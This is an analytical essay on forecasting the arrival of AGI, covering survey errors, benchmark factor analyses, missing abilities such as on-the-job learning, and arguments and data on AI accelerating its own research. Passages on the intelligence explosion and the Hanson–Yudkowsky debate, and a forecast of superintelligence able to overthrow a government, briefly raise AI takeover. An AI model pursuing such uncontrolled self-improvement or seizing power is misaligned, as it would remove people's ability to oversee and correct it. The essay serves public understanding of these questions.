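The late milestones are mostly games and physical skills, for which training mainly on text gives a model no particular advantage. Some may be less late than they look, because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, and leading laboratories have had little reason to put that much work into Angry Birds. Folding laundry is a better example of real difficulty, because a robot that did it well would be worth a lot of money and companies have been trying to build one.

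### Early results in mathematics

The largest errors concerned mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven questions, the Millennium Prize problems. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that the researchers' median date for AI solving a long-standing problem of this kind was about 2054. This was slightly later than the 2050 given in the 2023 survey, although AI had improved quickly in the year between.

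In September 2026, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, this milestone came less than two years after the 2024 respondents answered, about 28 years earlier than they predicted.

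In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This forecast is more optimistic than the 2024 survey's, but its condition is also easier to meet, because substantial help from AI counts.

Todd had given only a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He was in effect treating these as two abilities, the second of which might need a further advance. The same models gained both within a short time. This is one of the clearest cases of a belief in separate parts making a forecast too late, because Todd recorded the belief as well as the number.

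### Forecasts one or two years ahead

Todd also scored forecasts for the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

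In August 2025 Todd predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. AI solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent a year before that. Both forecasts were higher than most other panelists' forecasts.

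He attributes part of the error to how test scores rise. They tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent. A forecaster who expects equal steps will, in the early years, predict dates that are too late. Hanson's extrapolation has the same weakness, because it counts the first 5 percent of the distance as a twentieth of the work.

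Another group did much better over a single year. Epoch AI analyzed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had worked in AI for only a few years or not at all. Half of the group expected HLMI by 2030.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
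| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters only had to extend the trend in recent scores by twelve months, which gave a shared mistake much less time to grow. Their errors about AI's effects on the world were larger and also went in both directions. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

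Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better or worse on these questions than those who expected it later. A person can expect fast progress on tests and still think AGI is decades away, because they don't think the tests measure what AI still lacks. Good forecasts of separate test scores are therefore weak evidence about who is right about AGI.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its numbers with events and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. Todd nevertheless ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

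Forecasting from a single trend instead of a list of abilities did not prevent underestimates. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI would be able to do software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, succeeding half the time, up from about five hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. That measurement was very imprecise, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. But her case suggests that some recent underestimates came from a change in the speed of progress that almost everyone was slow to accept, whether or not they believed intelligence has separable parts.

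### Dates given in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when respondents expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this would happen before the end of the century. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

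Like FAOL, this milestone covers every occupation of a certain kind, yet its median date is 66 years earlier than the one AI Impacts obtained for FAOL in 2023. Some of the difference may come from leaving out physical jobs or from three more years of progress. But the assumption also excludes every date after 2100, and about half the probability in the FAOL forecast was on dates after 2116. So we can't tell from this comparison whether thinking about occupations one by one makes people expect a later date.

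The panel answered before the Navier–Stokes result, and its earlier forecasts of progress in mathematics and programming had been too low. If those errors had a common cause, they are a reason to move its dates for other intellectual work earlier too. How much earlier depends on how similar that work is to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check answers. Most panelists also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right.

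## Do today's models show one general ability or many?

Progress in mathematics is a better guide to progress in other intellectual work if AI models have one general ability rather than several. Psychologists have asked since 1904 whether people have one general ability or several, and they look for the answer in test scores. By their methods, language models seem to have a stronger general ability than people do. But the models also have some glaring weaknesses that are easy to miss with these methods.

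### How to extract a general factor

Suppose that four models take three tests.

| Model | Reading | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |

The analyst first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The analyst then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 0.8 for reading and mathematics, 0.8 for reading and coding, and 0.6 for mathematics and coding.

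Finally, the analyst finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Here the weights are about 0.61 for reading and 0.56 for each of the others. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. It accounts for 2.47 of the total variance of 3, or 82 percent, and an analyst could reasonably call it a general factor.

If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for

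(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

of the variance. Five tests with correlations of 0.5 give 60 percent, so a dominant factor doesn't require very similar scores. In human test batteries, the share is typically between 40 and 60 percent.

### From 90 percent to 77

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Fewer than half the cells in his table have a score, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on new ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. For those 19, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

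Krakauer's summary gives a fall from 90 percent to 77 percent by 2024, but the two figures cover different groups of models.

| Models | Number of models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same models, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
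| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The fairest comparison is between the two groups of seven, whose share fell from 92 to 77 percent. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialization. He argues that companies mostly built larger versions of similar models until early 2024, when their designs began to diverge.

He may be right, but the same fall could happen without any specialization. Suppose all five tests measure a single ability plus some random error, and the variance of that ability is nine times that of the error. The correlation between any two tests is then 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9, and the first component accounts for 92 percent of the variance. If the models become more alike, so that the standard deviation of their ability halves, its variance falls to 2.25 times that of the error. The correlation then drops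 to 0.69 and the first component's share to 75 percent. The spread may well have narrowed in 2024, because the average score rose from 59 to 80 percent and scores on some benchmarks were nearing the maximum.

The groups are also very small. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component still reached 58 percent about one time in twenty. The 64 percent figure comes from four models, too few for him to test. He found no statistically significant second factor in any group he could test.

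After Krakauer removed the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, and the average over all ten was −0.24. He concluded that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the method more or less guarantees a negative average. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing the factor leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, so their average correlation has to be close to −1/4. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests two loose groups of skills beneath the general factor.

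Larger studies also find a strong general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 66 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and a standard check supported only one factor. In a smaller 2023 study of 29 models on 27 tasks, Ryan Burnell and colleagues instead found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies used different methods and tests, and a set of similar tests will produce a stronger general factor than a varied one.

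### Why separate skills can produce one factor

Countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming also tend to win many in cycling and rowing, because they have more people and money. A table of medals would therefore show a strong general factor, even though swimming and cycling are different skills.

AI models also differ in resources, and larger models trained with more computation tend to do better on most tests. Companies train their models on much the same text from the internet and try to improve their scores on the same benchmarks. Krakauer tried to allow for part of this by removing the trend over time, which explained 47 to 72 percent of the variation on each core benchmark. Every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated, so the general factor doesn't come only from newer models being better. But two models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, and removing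 the trend doesn't correct for that.

A general factor can also arise without any difference in resources. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on many small, unrelated elements of the mind. Suppose there are 1,000 elements and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The first component of five such tests would explain 60 percent of the variance, as much as in people, although no element is general. More recently, psychologists have proposed that separate skills help each other grow, as reading helps a child learn mathematics.

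The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, but this matters less to a forecaster than to a psychologist. If more computation improves many separate skills at once, those skills will tend to arrive at similar times, and the 78-year wait for ten independent abilities doesn't apply. The explanation does affect how long the pattern should last. If computation is the common cause, the skills may stop improving together once companies can no longer afford to increase it.

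Correlations also don't show how models compare with people or which abilities all models lack, and a forecast of AGI needs both. If every model in the first table scored 20 points lower on coding, the correlations and the general factor would be the same. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance, so the test can't contribute to a factor.

### Ten abilities and one average

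*A Definition of AGI* avoids both problems by comparing models with a well-educated adult. Each of its ten abilities is worth 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) gives GPT-5's score as 58, but the ten published scores add up to 57. Hendrycks's group does not appear to have published a score for any later model. The last column below extends each ability's progress in a straight line.

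| Ability | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Year it reaches 10 at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 2029 |
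| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Adding the scores lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. A system with 90 percent in nine abilities and zero in the tenth averages 81 percent, which sounds close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system that could not store new memories would have a kind of amnesia even if its total were 90 percent, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

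A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is much stricter because a single zero makes the result zero. If the missing ability rises from zero to 10 percent, the ordinary average moves from 81 to 82, but the geometric mean jumps from zero to 72. A forecaster who uses the ordinary average will see steady progress, while one who uses the geometric mean will see none until the last ability appears.

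Fourati combines a range of averages, from the ordinary one to some stricter than the geometric mean. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent. The geometric mean and the stricter averages would be zero if any score were zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of the human level. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent, but replacing zeros with one thousandth instead would give it about 31 percent.

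The result also depends on how abilities are divided. This scheme counts storing memories and retrieving them as two abilities. If they counted as one, scored as the average of the two, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from zero to 54 percent, while its ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 61 percent. Splitting abilities more finely can lower the geometric mean, because it exposes zeros that an average had hidden. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning but zero on one component of it, working out an unstated rule from feedback. The stricter averages are better at revealing a serious weakness, but they are also more sensitive to how abilities are divided, and Hendrycks and colleagues took their divisions from research on people.

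### A straight line to 2029

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate the remaining 43 points would take

43 × 29 ÷ 30 ≈ 42 months,

and AGI would arrive in early 2029.

A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so two points can't show whether a straight line is the right shape. Small scoring errors would also change the projected date. Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to make their own judgments, and the date would move to early 2028 if GPT-5 deserved 62 points instead of 57, or to 2030 if it deserved 52.

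A more serious problem is that the abilities did not improve evenly. Reading, writing and mathematics supplied ten of the 30 points gained, but they are now at their maximum scores. Of the 43 points still missing, 23 are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, none of which improved between the two models. Extending the trend in the total score puts AGI in 2029, but extending each ability's trend separately gives a total that stalls at 77 and never reaches AGI. Both calculations use the same scores and assume steady progress. They differ only in whether they add up the abilities before or after extending the trend.

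The pessimistic version is also unreliable, because an ability can stay near zero and then improve very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which an AI has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent under the standard setup and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. A linear extrapolation from the earlier scores would not have predicted this increase. Astra's two results also show that a low score can partly reflect the software around a model.

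Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, made a more careful forecast from the same ten abilities by judging how hard each gap would be to close. They concluded that ordinary research and engineering would probably close every gap except memory storage, which needed a breakthrough. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. A model scoring above 95 has lost fewer than five points, so none of its abilities can be below half the human level. This makes 95 a much better threshold than 81, which a model could reach with one ability missing altogether.

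The forecast is close to the straight line, which reaches 95 in August 2028, but the reasoning is different. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to improve many weak abilities together, and treated only the ability to keep learning as a separate problem. In a later note, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the dates. But the dates are still judgments about how hard research will be, and the scores supply only the starting point.

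### Easy questions about pictures

Vision is a good test of whether abilities improve together, because recent models have been weak at it while excelling at mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four similar versions. At least three of four people had to solve the original question in each family, and at least one AI model had to get each version wrong. The exam therefore shows where models fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

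They tested 18 models, giving each question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, made up 73 percent of all wrong answers. An AI model classified the errors, and a second model's classification gave 72 percent. Some concentration of visual errors was inevitable because 58 percent of the questions had pictures, but models went wrong on those questions at least about twice as often as on the rest. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

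People did best on vision and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, while models did the reverse, much as Moravec's paradox would suggest. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The comparison is slightly unfair to people, who had no calculators and made clerical errors.

Kelly and colleagues found a more striking result when they let models reason for longer. They counted a family of problems as solved only if a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each. With extra reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. This is better evidence for separable abilities than any correlation, because the researchers changed one thing and some abilities improved much more than others. It resembles the evidence from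 brain injuries that damage one ability and leave the rest intact. It does not show that vision needs its own invention, since better training on images might be enough.

The gap is also narrowing quickly. On the same strict measure, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 30.5 percent of the vision families and its successor, Fable 5.2, solved 62.4 percent. GPT-6 Astra solved 73.9 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra solved 90.2 percent. Many of the remaining failures are lapses in consistency. A model that is right 99 percent of the time would have only an 85 percent chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. Among the better models, failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the others, which would be surprising if the model lacked the ability entirely.

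The exam's results can also be used to look for a general factor, because Kelly and colleagues report a score for each of the 18 models in four broad categories: mathematics and rule-following, reasoning and language, spatial tasks, and vision. When the method from the start of this section is applied to those scores, the first component explains about 90 percent of the variance, the same share that Krakauer found. Vision scores correlate with mathematics scores at about 0.87, even though vision is the models' weakest category. These results come partly from including small, cheap models that do worse at nearly everything.

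A strong general factor can therefore coexist with a large gap in one ability. The evidence supports forecasting much of the progress in language, mathematics, programming and even vision from a common trend, such as the one in Epoch AI's index, but not assuming that every ability will reach the human level at the same time. The general factor provides no evidence either way about abilities that no model yet has, so a forecaster has to judge separately how long each will take.

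## Can one missing or decisive ability set the date?

Some forecasters base the date of AGI on a single ability. One argument is that AGI has to wait for an ability models still lack, usually learning on the job. Another is that machines only need to become good at AI research, because they can then develop the remaining abilities themselves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was known for the missing-ability argument. In November 2026 he also accepted the research argument and moved his forecast several years earlier.

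### An employee who never learns

In a June 2025 essay, Patel explained why he didn't think AGI was close. He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice, while a language model is no better at a job after a hundred days than after one. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves. The teacher writes better instructions for each new student, but nobody learns to play. He gave even odds that AI could do his small business's taxes by 2028, and that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

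His argument has three premises:

1. AGI requires the ability to learn on the job.
2. Current models lack it, and making them larger will not supply it.
3. Human researchers will need years to find out how to supply it.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since much human work depends on months of accumulated experience. The second had some support from tests in which Hendrycks and colleagues scored both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at zero for storing long-term memories. The date comes from the third premise, which has the least evidence.

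John McCarthy thought nobody could supply such a date. In a set of questions and answers about AI, he wrote that most researchers believed "new fundamental ideas are required", and that it was therefore impossible to predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. If he was right, Patel could defend his first two premises but not his date of 2032.

A forecaster can still estimate when a problem of unknown difficulty will be solved, using the rule of thumb that the chance of its remaining unsolved halves each time the total effort spent on it doubles. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, which is a large part of the problem of learning on the job. If researchers have worked on it at a constant rate for the 37 years since, the median wait is another 37 years, until 2063. If the field has grown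 so fast that total effort doubles every four years, the median wait is four years. The forecast depends on how fast research effort grows, and machines that did research would make that effort grow much faster.

### The premise that changed

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI to match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field, a higher standard than AGI, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

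In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. He replaced only the third premise, and now thinks models that lack the ability can do the research that supplies it.

Mathematics persuaded Patel. An OpenAI system took 88 hours to produce its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. He also thinks these abilities matter less in AI research, because a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new method produces a better model, and can measure that. He thinks persistence and a wide knowledge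 of the literature could achieve a lot there. He cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

Patel expects automated research to fit as much progress into one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six. Suppose the missing ability needs ten more years of work at the old pace, and automated research begins in two years. The total wait is then

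2 + (10 − 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 3.3 years,

so the ability arrives in the spring of 2030 instead of late 2036. If it needs twenty years of work, it arrives at the end of 2031. On these assumptions, doubling the difficulty of the missing ability delays it by less than two years, so Patel no longer needs a good estimate of how hard it is.

Patel's argument does require that AI research be possible without it. Human researchers remember which experiments failed last month and why, and a model that forgets this may be a poor researcher even if it can solve any well-defined problem. Patel answers that AI research has many measurable goals, so a model can make progress by trying things and checking the results. That is plausible for making training faster, but less clearly true of projects whose results take months.

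### The last invention

The idea that machines could take over the design of machines is much older. In 1965 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion". He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that people would build one in the twentieth century.

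Good's machine already surpasses people at everything when the intelligence explosion begins, so the explosion comes after AGI and can't bring it closer. The current version of the argument requires only a machine that surpasses people at AI research. If intelligence were indivisible, that machine would also surpass people at everything else. The newer argument therefore predicts an earlier date for AGI only if the ability to do AI research can come before other abilities.

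In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might be enough to build a mind, and that one project could then improve itself far beyond everyone else, perhaps within weeks. He pointed out that human brains are only a few times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, yet people have achieved far more. Hanson thought that a capable mind consists mostly of a huge number of small, separately acquired pieces of knowledge and skill. He asked readers to imagine a company that planned to secretly develop tools that improve one another until it could take over most industries. He suggested that investors would laugh, because tools come from all over the economy and no small set of them improves the others enough.

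Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right. The transformer is a fairly simple idea that produced many abilities, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But it needed an enormous amount of text written by other people, and several companies have stayed roughly level since, which is closer to what Hanson expected. They never settled whether a set of research tools can improve itself quickly. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live version of the debate in 2011 and, as Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026) mentions, arranged a new panel on the question for October 2026.

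Eric Drexler described a third possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). AI research consists of tasks such as preparing data, designing networks and running tests, and a separate AI service could automate each one. Research would speed up even though no single system could do everything. General ability would come from the whole collection of services, which could develop a new one for any task people wanted done. On this view, people would get most of the benefits of AGI from separate services.

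Laboratories are automating research gradually, much as Drexler expected. Patel reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Drexler had imagined many specialized services doing these tasks, but one general model does most of them.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has turned the research argument into a quantitative model with three stages:

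1. AI takes over programming. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, which a leading AI company would value more than all its human software engineers.
2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company would then rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
3. These researchers improve AI until it is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and eventually far better.

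Progress in each stage speeds up research, which produces better AI that speeds up research further. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a higher standard than AGI, so AGI should arrive no later.

The AI Futures Project published the model in December 2025 to replace the one behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario, Kokotajlo and Alexander describe AI systems that make research ten times as fast by mid-2027, then a superhuman AI researcher, and then superintelligence by the end of the year. The new model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, partly because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

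The dates moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons. The first is that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling faster than the group had assumed. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that it doubled about every four months, instead of every five and a half. The second is that Kokotajlo lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder from completing tasks that take a person three years to completing tasks that take one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

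In August the group added a different method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation. They began with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

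5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months,

so the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 4, the average in an April survey of Anthropic's staff, gives September 2027. Starting from 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, gives the spring of 2030. The date is very sensitive to how much AI already helps, and until November outsiders had little evidence about that.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

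The evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and sent a small team to work inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

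METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI.

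In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its study, worked out what METR's figure would imply for researchers' productivity. Progress comes from more training computation and better algorithms. If computation grows at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to make up the difference. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labor, so labor has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raised this to roughly ten times because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff reported a multiple of twelve in informal polls. Cotra noted that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, gives superintelligence within a year.

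Few forecasters had expected this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. Within a week of the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

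| Published | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

All these dates are medians except those from November, when every member of the group thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They supported this with several extrapolations, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Nearly all of these methods relied on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

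They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In their model, it can hardly come before the Superhuman AI Researcher. So even someone certain that the researcher would arrive in time would need to give at least a 35 to 65 percent chance that it would master virtually every other kind of cognitive work by the end of 2027, a step METR had not measured at all.

### How much of the speedup came from AI?

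Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI made researchers so productive. Karthik Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He then pointed out that METR had ruled out extra computation for training but not for experiments. In a model of Greenblatt's,

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45,

so twice the usual experiment computation makes software progress 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast with no help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that if Anthropic did this in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

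AI could still be called the indirect cause, since Anthropic would have bought the extra computation in response to it. But the distinction matters a lot for a forecast, because AI can go on improving itself on the computers a company already has, while extra computation requires chips, power and money.

He also thinks the staff polls are implausible. In the same model, a sevenfold increase in labor is worth as much as multiplying the computation for experiments by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about eleven. Researchers with that much help should prefer losing 91 percent of their computation to losing their AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was about 30 percent, which implies a speedup of 1.3. But OpenAI asked them to compare its best models with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the speedup over working without AI must be larger, though it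 could still be far below seven.

### From AI research to everything else

By late November the published forecasts differed widely.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 1 in 3 chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow a government |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50 percent for AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
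| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer on AI | Somewhat under 50 percent for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil, researcher at Google DeepMind | About 20 percent for AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence in 2027 unlikely |
| Nathan Lambert, AI researcher | Much research on training current kinds of model automated in two to three years, without general superintelligence |

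Christiano's figure comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Mowshowitz's from *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Erdil's and Kokotajlo's from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Several of these forecasts assume that nobody slows AI development.

Lambert's date for automating a large part of AI research is not far from the AI Futures Project's, yet he draws the opposite conclusion about AGI. The argument for a short timeline has two premises, and he accepts only something like the first:

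1. The ability to do AI research can run ahead of other abilities.
2. What the research produces will improve those other abilities as well.

The first premise requires intelligence to be separable, and the second requires improvements to be general. They are compatible because the first concerns a trained model's abilities, which can be uneven even if the method that trained it works for almost anything. The inventors of the transformer wanted better machine translation, and models built on their design now also generate images and write software. Patel adds that developers tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems before these models proved useful elsewhere.

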